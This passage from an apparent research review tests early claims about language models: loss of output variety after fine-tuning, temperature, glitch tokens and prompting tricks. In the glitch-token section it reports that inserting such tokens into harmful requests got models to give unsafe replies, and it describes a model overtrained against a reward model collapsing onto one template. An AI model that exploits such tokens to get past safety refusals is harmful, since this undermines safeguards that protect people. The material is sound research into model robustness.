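Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety came at SFT, and DPO removed little more. The Instruct line lost a large share at each of the first two stages and ended with about as much variety as the Think line. A related measure estimates the number of distinct answers among the sixteen. It averaged about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models.

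The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think model that had just been through SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had 38% of its variety left, and the Instruct stage raised that to 62%. This shows that further SFT on broader examples can restore some variety, which fits the view that the examples matter. But the Think and Instruct lines differ in their starting points and DPO data as well as their SFT examples, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the number of teachers. Measuring that would require training copies of one base model on examples from two teachers and from twenty, with everything else the same.

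The experiment also confirms that word counts can be a misleading measure of variety. On story prompts, the final Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model told a narrower range of stories in more varied wording. A language model acting as judge still preferred its stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

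To check whether the long reasoning was responsible, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer. Variety stayed low on most tasks, and they concluded that the loss lies in the model's weights (its learned parameters) and not in the format. But on summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled the average distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety was probably error.

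### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer?

A model's sixteen answers to a mathematics problem vary less if it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety both among all answers and among only the correct ones, on the six tasks where software could check the answers. If a drop in variety disappears when the wrong answers are left out, it came from better accuracy.

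The result depends heavily on the task. In a test of instructions with checkable conditions, such as a word limit, 83% of the loss of variety remained when only correct answers were compared. The share was between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, HumanEval. The base model rarely solved the HumanEval problems, so most of its apparent variety there came from different wrong answers. The HumanEval figure is also based on few problems, because the comparison needs at least two correct answers out of sixteen.

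The loss of variety among correct answers makes it less useful to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, which is a common way to improve accuracy. On school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its mistakes differed from one another and its correct answers agreed. The Think model was still much more accurate, but the method only raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4%, because its sixteen answers were almost always the same.

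For stories and contested questions, software can't mark an answer as correct, so this method can't separate useful from useless variety. These are also the tasks where people complain most about sameness. On one set of questions about values, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety.

### Does RLHF remove variety as well?

The Olmo 3 experiment can't directly show which part of training removes the variety. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify, such as a correct number or working code. The developers used neither a model of human preferences nor a KL penalty.

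That makes RL-Zero a useful test of the claim by Sinha and colleagues, since it was trained to maximise reward without restraint. It kept 93% of the variety. The pull towards one answer therefore need not remove much variety in practice, at least when many different answers earn full marks. In the Instruct line, though, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics problems. RL-Zero may have stayed varied partly because the training changed it so little. Its variants solved only 50% to 61% of those problems, close to the base model's 56%, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

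DPO is closer to RLHF because it learns from preferences and its inventors derived it from the same formula. In the Instruct line, it cut variety by 23 points. But some of the preferences used there came from a GPT model acting as judge rather than from human raters.

The direct evidence on RLHF is scattered, but most of it suggests that RLHF reduces variety. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reproduces summaries from an OpenAI experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model too hard against a reward model built from human ratings. The model filled in the same template whatever the post was about, including the misspelling "postponees". OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. In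 the Conjecture comparison, however, text-davinci-003 had no lower entropy than its base model, though that comparison used only a few prompts and measured single tokens.

The evidence **does not support** janus's explanation of text-davinci-002's behaviour, because OpenAI trained that model by another method, though it could still have inherited the behaviour from an RLHF model. The broader claim that RLHF makes answers less varied **held in a narrower form**. RLHF can reduce variety, but so can SFT on narrow examples, and in the Olmo 3 models SFT reduced it more than any other stage.

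### Can a higher temperature undo the loss?

Janus also claimed that the collapse was not equivalent to lowering the temperature, and that raising the temperature would not reverse it. Janus supported this with only one question, about bugs, at two temperatures, but the arithmetic makes the claim plausible.

Suppose a tuned model gives one token a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative 1%, and each of 50,000 nonsensical tokens one in a billion. The nonsensical tokens together have a probability of 0.005%. At a temperature of 1.4, the main token still has 95%, the alternative has 3.6% and the nonsense has 1.8%. At 1.9, the alternative rises only to 4.4% but the nonsense rises to 46%, which is roughly what janus saw.

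Temperature also never changes the order of the options, since raising every probability to the same power leaves the largest one largest. If tuning has moved 97 from the middle of the ranking to first place, 97 stays first at every temperature. Training with a reward acts like a lower temperature only if the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the base model's probability. Raters have their own reasons for liking an answer, so this would be a coincidence.

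Karouzos and colleagues tested the idea by switching the base model from its recommended settings (temperature 1.0) to the ones used in their study (temperature 0.6). This made its answers 11% less varied, while SFT in the Think line removed 62% of the variety. The 11% probably understates the effect of temperature, because the recommended settings also discard more of the unlikely tokens. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a lower temperature alone is unlikely to explain the loss from SFT.

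The claim **held** for random numbers, since West and Potts also found that changing the temperature did not remove their tuned models' bias. There is less evidence for open-ended writing. Besides janus's trial, there is a 2025 study by Verine and colleagues, which Karouzos and colleagues cite for the finding that temperature can't recover variety lost in training. A higher temperature still spreads out a tuned model's probabilities, though it doesn't restore the base model's, so the claim on the writer Gwern Branwen's *mode collapse* page that post-training leaves the temperature setting useless goes too far.

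### Where do the favourite answers come from?

Janus noticed that text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, except that both ranked 42 highly. If so, the tuned model's ranking comes mostly from tuning. But davinci was probably not text-davinci-002's true base model, and the comparison used the same few prompts for both, although a base model's answer depends strongly on the wording.

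Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) took the wording into account in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They used fifteen tasks with a limited set of answers, such as picking a random digit, rolling a die or naming a prime number under 50. For each task they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. They tested the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage in two openly documented model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

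The base models' answers depended on the opening. One opening produced a peak at 7 and another a strong preference for 1. After SFT, the model gave nearly the same spread of answers whatever the opening. That spread closely matched the one the base model had produced for a particular opening, which Samanta and colleagues call the seed, after the seed from which a crystal grows. DPO and reinforcement learning then sharpened the existing peaks. The share of probability on the seed's main answers was about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tulu 3. One task, picking a random number between 1 and 500, did not follow the pattern, perhaps because probabilities spread over so many numbers are hard to compare.

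A tuned model may answer every prompt the way its base model answers one kind of prompt. Anyone who compares the two models on a different kind of prompt would then find different rankings, even though the tuned model's favourites came from the base model. This would explain why janus saw no relation between the two.

The evidence for a seed is weaker than the crystal comparison suggests, because Samanta and colleagues found it by searching the base model's 100 spreads for the one closest to the result of SFT. With 100 candidates, one will often be fairly close by chance. They also report that a seed from one family's base model fits the other family's tuned models, but they chose that seed by its closeness to the other family's results. The match could mean that both base models learned the same human habits, such as a liking for 7. A stricter test would choose the seed before fine-tuning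 begins and then check whether the model settles on it, which Samanta and colleagues leave for future work. They could not find a seed for colour names or one-word metaphors about time, which have too many possible answers for 100 openings to cover.

The claim that favourite answers have nothing to do with the base model is **not supported**. The two model families that Samanta and colleagues tested are evidence against it, as is the Llama base model in West and Potts's experiment, which already leaned towards 7. Whether text-davinci-002 came to favour 97 in the same way is **untested**. OpenAI has withdrawn the model, and the earlier models whose answers it was trained on may have had their own favourites.

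## Why do some tokens make a model misbehave?

A language model stores each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token occurs in a text. Training tends to give related tokens similar vectors, so the vocabulary falls into clusters. When Rumbelow and Watkins came upon their strange strings, they were looking for the token nearest to the middle of each cluster and expected a typical word. The strings had nothing to do with the clusters. Among them were " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (A space at the start is part of the token.)

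The strings' vectors lie close to the centre of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, an openly available model that uses GPT-2's tokens, the average token is 1.00 away from the centre and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 away. A vector this close to the centre of the vocabulary can be nearer to the centre of a cluster than the cluster's own members are.

### What the models did with the strings

A web search turned up nothing useful about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception", but it stalled on most of the strings. For " Smartstocks", it answered "Followers" at first and "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark.

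The older instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave stranger replies. Some were evasions, such as "I can't hear you" or a claim that the user was not authorised to see the information. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it wrote "You're a jerk." It replaced " DevOnline" with "dog", and it spelled out unrelated words letter by letter. Sometimes it produced a different glitch token that it could not repeat when asked directly.

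Some prompts gave different replies on different runs even at temperature 0, which should be impossible. For " guiActiveUn", the model wrote "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens had almost the same probability, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model chose. People at OpenAI told them that such rounding errors were a known but rare problem. The guess is reasonable, but Rumbelow and Watkins did not check whether the probabilities were that close.

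Their search of the full vocabulary left a few thousand candidate tokens, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of fifty. This reduced the number to 374. Using their own judgement, they classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused". Most of the confused ones were fragments that the model completed, such as "ignty", which it returned as "sovereignty".

The follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), added a control. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of a string being repeated and then gave them 85 glitch tokens. GPT2-small repeated 18, GPT-J repeated 17 and GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, repeated 43. The same models repeated between 82 and 100 of 100 ordinary English words, and between 89 and 100 of 100 nonsense strings, so the failures can't be explained by the text being meaningless. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several common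 tokens, but it encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token that the model has hardly ever seen.

### How a token can go almost unseen

Developers usually build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats the process. GPT-2's vocabulary took about 50,000 of these steps, and each new token received the next free number.

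The developers then train the model, often on a different collection of text. A string that was common in the first collection and rare in the second has its own token, but the model is barely trained on it. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a partial explanation. They thought OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web pages and trained the models on more carefully selected text, and many of the strings seemed to them to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads.

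Forum users have since traced most of the strings, and many of them fit the debris theory. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are the names of Reddit users who were active in a group that counts upwards, one number per post. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code behind a shop's web pages. A single document can produce several such tokens. In the published data behind StarCoder2, an open model for program code, one file demonstrating very long variable names produced several long tokens, and one file of Wordle solutions produced tokens in Swiss German.

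But the tracing also revealed a group of glitch tokens that the theory does not explain. One is " practition". GPT-2's vocabulary also contains " practitioner" and " practitioners", and the tokenizer uses those whenever it can. It needs the fragment only when somebody misspells the word or a line break splits it. OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, contains text about practitioners but only thirteen such cases.

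Many of these fragments are recognizable from their token numbers. "InstoreAndOnline" is token 40,241 and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is 40,242. The program formed the shorter string and joined it to "Buyable" in the next step, so the shorter string probably almost never occurred outside the longer one. Once the longer token existed, the tokenizer rarely produced the shorter one. This can happen even if the developers build the vocabulary and train the model on the same text.

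### What an untrained vector does

A token's input vector starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it only when the token appears in the text. The vector of an unseen token therefore stays close to its random start. If the model is trained with weight decay, which shrinks the numbers slightly at each step, the vector moves towards zero instead. In both cases, a model asked to repeat the token receives a vector with no learned meaning and has to build its reply from the rest of the prompt. This would explain the reply "I can't hear you" rather well, but it is still a guess.

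Writing a token is a separate problem from reading it. To choose its next token, a model turns the text so far into a vector h and gives every token a score, the dot product of h and the token's output vector (found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results). The token with the highest score is the most likely. GPT-2 uses the same vector to read and write a token, while GPT-J uses separate vectors.

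Suppose a vocabulary has four ordinary tokens whose output vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), form a diamond, and a glitch token inside the diamond at (0.2, 0.1). If h is (2, 1), the ordinary tokens score 2, 1, −2 and −1. The glitch token scores only 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, even though h points exactly in its direction. Making h ten times longer raises the glitch token's score to 5, but it also raises the best ordinary token's score to 20.

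This holds for any h. A point inside the diamond is a weighted average of the corners, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. At temperature 0 the model will never write the token. At temperature 1 the probability of writing it is 13% for h = (2, 1) and about 0.00003% for the longer h.

The example assumes that the glitch token lies inside the cloud of other tokens. That is plausible for GPT2-small and GPT-J, where glitch tokens are close to the centre, although a GPT-J token's input vector doesn't determine where its output vector lies. Rumbelow and Watkins reported a day after their first post that in GPT2-xl the same tokens tend to lie as far from the centre as possible. The claim that glitch tokens lie near the centre of the vocabulary therefore **held in a narrower form**.

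Another account of the output side can also apply to GPT2-xl. Every training step pushes the tokens that did not come next in the text away from h. Unused tokens are never pushed back toward h, so they all drift the same way, away from the average h. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first number of h is nearly always positive. An unused token might then drift to (−3, 0), far outside the diamond. For h = (2, 1) it would score −6, lower than any other token, so the model still can't write it.

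### The first systematic test

The drift account comes from Land and Bartolo (2024), who used it in *Fishing for Magikarp* to search for glitch tokens automatically. They wanted a method that would work on any model with published weights, without anyone reading the model's replies.

Their method first ranks tokens by how undertrained they appear to be. For models like GPT-2, which use one vector per token for both input and output, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference u. They then calculate 1 − cos(e, u) for every token vector e. A value near zero means the vector points in nearly the same direction as u. For models with separate input and output vectors, they use the length of the input vector, since weight decay shrinks it when the token doesn't occur in training.

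Land and Bartolo then test the 2% of tokens that look least trained, using three prompts that make repetition almost unavoidable. One gives many examples of a device that copies its input, another shows an assistant that keeps giving the same reply about what a phrase means, and the third just repeats the token. They count a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more in any of the three prompts. This is a strict test, because a normal token gets a high probability.

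The researchers checked the ranking on OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in its training data. The indicators followed those counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. When the researchers ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens, they confirmed 191 problem tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2% of the ranking.

The table shows part of their results. The shares are calculated from their counts.

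| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Tokens | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 50,295 | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | its own | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
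| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | its own | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |

Every model tested had some confirmed problem tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because the model failed on 83% of the candidates and there are likely to be more below the cut-off.

GPT-NeoX and OLMo are the most informative pair. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same data for the vocabulary and the model, and only ten problem tokens were confirmed. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained the model on other data, and 178 were confirmed. The same thing happened with GPT-J and Phi-2, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the difference is in the direction the explanation predicts. The examples from GPT-NeoX are fragments such as "FFIRMED"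 and " affidav", the kind of token that should remain when the two sets of data match.

Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in either of the GPT-2 models they tested. The most famous glitch token is apparently not a severe one in the GPT-2 family, whose vocabulary it comes from.

The claim that some tokens make models misbehave **held**, and for many more models than Rumbelow and Watkins had tried. The rough explanation, that the model hardly saw these tokens in training, also held. The reasons for that now include fragments left over from building the tokenizer's vocabulary, as well as mismatches between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. Why one token produces an insult and another the word "distribute" is **untested**.

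### Do current models still have them?

Developers have known about the problem since 2023 and have had a public tool for finding these tokens since 2024. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for program code, uses Land and Bartolo's test as its main measure of how a tokenizer affects the trained model. Other detection methods have followed. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) lists GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of suspicious vectors, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make a model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

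Outsiders can't inspect the vectors of commercial models, so they have to work from the replies. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) used only the API to look for tokens that left the model unsure of its next token, and found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo hid suspicious strings in a list of "passwords" and asked chatbots to reformat the list without changing them. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of them wrong. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary and a new set of problem tokens, including some that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Willison (2025) linked to an exploration of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, in which the token " Nameeee" was mistaken for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

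*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent systematic count. It tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each model was asked to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and a token was classed as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens in each vocabulary are glitch tokens.

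That does not mean the problem has grown thirtyfold since 2024, because language models are bad at counting characters in general, and between 15% and 29% of the faulty tokens failed only that task. If only the repetition task counts, the shares drop to between 6.8% and 9.6%, still far above Land and Bartolo's figures. The 2% cut-off can't explain much of this gap, because Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.4% when they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary.

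The two studies probably differ mainly because they used different tests. Land and Bartolo took the best of several attempts and counted a failure only if the probability of the model producing the token stayed under 1%. Tang and colleagues took one answer at temperature 0 and required an exact match. They also included pieces of characters, which Land and Bartolo left out. A fragment like "ignty" could easily fail the later test and pass the earlier one. So could a token whose leading space the model drops, which Land and Bartolo noticed models often do with ordinary tokens. Model size also matters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed on 22,026 tokens, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary, failed on 15,878. Some of these tokens are therefore hard for a weaker model rather than inherently broken.

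Tang and colleagues also give the best evidence that the fault lies in the token, not the text. They replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the model. A program tried several replacements for each token and kept the one that worked best. On test questions worded differently from those used in the search, this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens, and 82% of those that had failed at repetition. Splitting each token into the two pieces it was made from fixed only about 40%. An older method, which adjusts only the faulty token's vector by mixing in the vectors of similar normal tokens, fixed 58%.

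The failures can matter in ordinary use. For each token in a sample, the unrepaired models had to answer a question about the string, copy it and complete code that contained it. They failed at least one of these tasks 71% of the time. When Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it.

So current open models still have glitch tokens, though the severe kind probably makes up a much smaller share of the vocabulary than the headline figure. The evidence on the newest commercial models is thin. Tang and colleagues cite user reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these are forum posts, and the one about GPT-6 is a bug report about a reply that repeated itself endlessly, which can have other causes.

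### Can glitch tokens show which base model an assistant came from?

Four days after the first post, *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, by janus, proposed using the tokens to identify which base model an Instruct model came from. If an unseen token's vector stays near its random starting value, a model's response to the token depends on that value. Models derived from the same base model should therefore make the same errors on the token, unlike unrelated models.

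Janus asked seven of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and, for each model, noted a token it strongly favoured at the start of its answer or partway through. They then looked up the probability each of five base models gave those tokens after the same prompt.

| Tuned model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re", 24% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
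| text-babbage-001 | "An", 65% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go", 12% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc", 67% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e", 23% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis", 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist", 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% |

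The base model code-davinci-002 tended to answer either "disperse" or "distribute", and each of its descendants had settled on one of those words. Janus had earlier treated davinci as the base model for text-davinci-002, but davinci hardly ever gave either word.

The rest of the table is less convincing. Janus counted text-babbage-001 as a match because babbage gave "An" about two and a half times the probability of the next model. Babbage also leads by about that factor for text-davinci-001, but there janus concluded that no base model matched. That was sensible, since babbage is much smaller than davinci and can't be its ancestor. But the same margin gave the right answer in one case and a wrong one in the other, and only the models' names distinguished the two. The prompts also differ between rows, with no stated rule for choosing them.

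This was not a blind test either. Janus wrote that code-davinci-002 was already known to be the base of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and commenters on Conjecture's replication study gave the same lineage. A commenter on janus's post asked for a proper count of false matches and missed matches on models of known origin, which the post does not contain. The match **held** for both models, provided that the lineage janus took for granted is right. The idea is **untested** as a general method for identifying base models.

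The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that these tokens can show which vocabulary a model uses. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that Llama 2 models typically fail on, which fitted evidence from a leak that it was derived from Llama 2. Strings that broke Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which fitted signs that Anthropic had changed its tokenizer. Such tests do not by themselves identify a model's base model, because unrelated models can share a vocabulary, as GPT-J and Phi-2 do.

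### Does " petertodd" mean anything?

The token " petertodd" comes from the online name of a Bitcoin developer, Peter Todd. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat it, one reply spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" in capital letters with hyphens between them. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page lists three later posts by Watkins about the token, from April 2023 to December 2024. The last is about a "duality" between " petertodd" and another glitch token, " Leilan". These outputs led to the idea that the model treats " petertodd" as a dark figure and " Leilan" as its opposite.

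GPT-3 did produce such text, but it also answered requests to repeat " petertodd" with "nuts and balls" and "nutman", spelled out in the same way, and nobody built a theory on those replies. In the same experiments, about 15% of many thousands of replies contained "newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" with no obvious significance. People who read thousands of odd replies will remember the ominous ones.

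Other tokens also produced sinister and religious replies. GPT-3 output "Deity" for every version of the request to repeat " Dragonbound". GPT2-xl's replies to glitch tokens sometimes included the opening of the Ten Commandments or a claim to be the most powerful entity in the universe.

Even if a theme recurred reliably, that would not show that the token had a meaning. Tuned models tend to repeat the same answer, and janus's post notes that tuned models' odd behaviour on these tokens was much more structured than that of base models. A model that happened to treat an empty vector as a villain could produce villain stories every time. The name may also have picked up associations in the usual way, from training text. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins thought that GPT's training data included Todd's website, and the name can be split into different tokens when it appears in a web address.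 The model would have had a chance to learn those tokens.

The symbolic reading is untested. To test it fairly, researchers could choose a list of themes in advance, collect several hundred replies for " petertodd", for twenty other glitch tokens and for twenty unfamiliar usernames, and have people sort the replies by theme without knowing which prompt each came from. Anyone could run this test on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are still public.

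## Which prompting tricks found by users improve answers?

Chatbot users widely shared advice on how to word a prompt, such as asking for the steps, offering the model a tip, or telling it that it is an expert. These tricks are easier to test than most of the early claims because many questions have a known right answer. A researcher can ask the model the same questions with and without a trick and compare the number of correct answers.

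### Asking for the steps

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon and early customers of OpenAI's API found that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, but often succeeded if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and academic groups later rediscovered it several times under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought".

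The early LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* shows how much of the work the human did. Its writer wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. In a long conversation, the writer got the model to split the task into two steps, taking the first number off the list and adding it to a running total, and then ran a separate copy of GPT-3 for each step. A full run needed two re-rolls after the model failed to give an answer, and the model struggled with larger sums. A commenter who pasted in a similar opening question got only the advice to use "recursive_sum()". The writer replied that nobody would get the exact results without copying the whole conversation, and that the commenter had perhaps given up too early. Another commenter predicted that the most shared examples would be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see.

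Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the comparison that these reports lacked. They put eight solved problems before each test question, either with only the answers or with a few short sentences of reasoning as well. With the reasoning included, the largest GPT-3 model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Only models with about 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Even large models gained very little or did worse on problems that need only one step.

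Wei and colleagues also tested whether something other than the reasoning explained the improvement. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers when the models wrote a row of dots before answering, which tested whether extra computation alone was enough, and when they wrote the reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped with one-step and two-step problems but not much with GSM8K. To rule out a lucky choice of examples, they had three people write the reasoning independently, and all three versions were much more accurate than direct answers.

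*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that solved examples were unnecessary. Adding the same phrase, "Let's think step by step", before the answer improved results on arithmetic, logic puzzles and tasks such as joining the last letters of several words.

Gwern's explanation is that GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation per token and has no memory apart from the text, so it can use an intermediate result only if it has written it down. People rarely show their working on the web, so a model that imitates web text will try to answer at once. The experiments by Wei and colleagues fit this account, since extra tokens without reasoning didn't help, and neither did reasoning written after the answer.

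Errors also compound over several steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves 59% of five-step problems (0.9⁵). If writing out the steps raises that to 99% per step, it solves 95%, while accuracy on one-step problems rises only from 90% to 99%. A small model that gets 60% of the steps right will solve only 8% of five-step problems, even if it writes out the steps.

The phrase does not help on every task. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain on pattern puzzles with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's scores for a robot's behaviour with people's scores. With the phrase added, GPT-4 sometimes wrote no reasoning and sometimes wrote it after the score. When the researchers required the reasoning first,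 GPT-4's scores still matched people's less closely than they did without any reasoning.

The users' observation about arithmetic **held**, almost exactly as they described it. The general advice to ask for steps **held in a narrower form**, for large models and for problems with several steps and one right answer. The studies above used models that would otherwise have answered at once. Developers now train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought without being asked, so adding the phrase to their prompts is unlikely to produce the gains seen in 2022. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that such training improves accuracy, but that the written reasoning does not necessarily match what happens inside the model.

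### How a useless wording can look useful

The people who found the step-by-step trick usually did so by trying one prompt after another. Gwern (2020) wrote that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. In his guide to GPT-3, he states the general principle that the question is "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a set of notes for other users, gives much the same advice.

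The principle is sound for testing whether a model can do something at all, because one success that isn't a lucky guess shows that it can. It is a poor way to test whether a particular wording helps.

If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 points. A user who tries one new wording will see no gain on average. A user who tries twenty and keeps the best will typically score about 78, because the highest of twenty scores averages almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. That eight-point gain is luck, and the winning prompt will average about 70 when it is run again. With 19,800 answers per wording instead of 100, the best of twenty would gain only about 0.6 percentage points.

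*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times with each wording of the prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy under these two wordings differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs per wording, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than 25 points on any of the 198 questions, so these differences are real.

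The differences between the two wordings also cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of its runs. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 percentage points higher with the polite wording, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and GPT-4o scored 4 points lower, which could be. By stricter measures, the two wordings did not differ significantly in either model.

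A user who tries several wordings on one question may find one that works better for that question but not for others. Changes to a prompt can have very large effects on older models. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the examples in the prompt moved GPT-3's accuracy on one test from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Whether a prompting trick appears to help can depend on the measure. Meincke and colleagues also removed an instruction that told the model how to format its answer. When a question counted as correct only if all 100 runs were right, GPT-4o scored 8.6 points higher with the instruction. When a majority was enough, the difference was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could report that the instruction matters or that it doesn't.

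### Tips and threats

In late 2023 the programmer Theia Vogel joked online about ChatGPT asking for a tip for checking code. Another user wondered whether tipping would improve its performance, so Vogel added offers of a tip to a request for machine-learning code. Mauran reported in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that the answers became longer.

Press coverage made the claim broader. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* called Vogel's posts "a new study", and its headline added accuracy, which a count of length can't show. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* then covered a paper on 26 prompting strategies and reported that tips improved responses by "up to" 45%. An "up to" figure is the best of several results, so it has the same problem as the best of twenty wordings.

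In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested whether offering a model a tip changes its accuracy. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 eleven tasks with known answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a film review is positive. Each model gave 11,000 answers for each wording of the prompt, at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

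| Added to the prompt | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 2, 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
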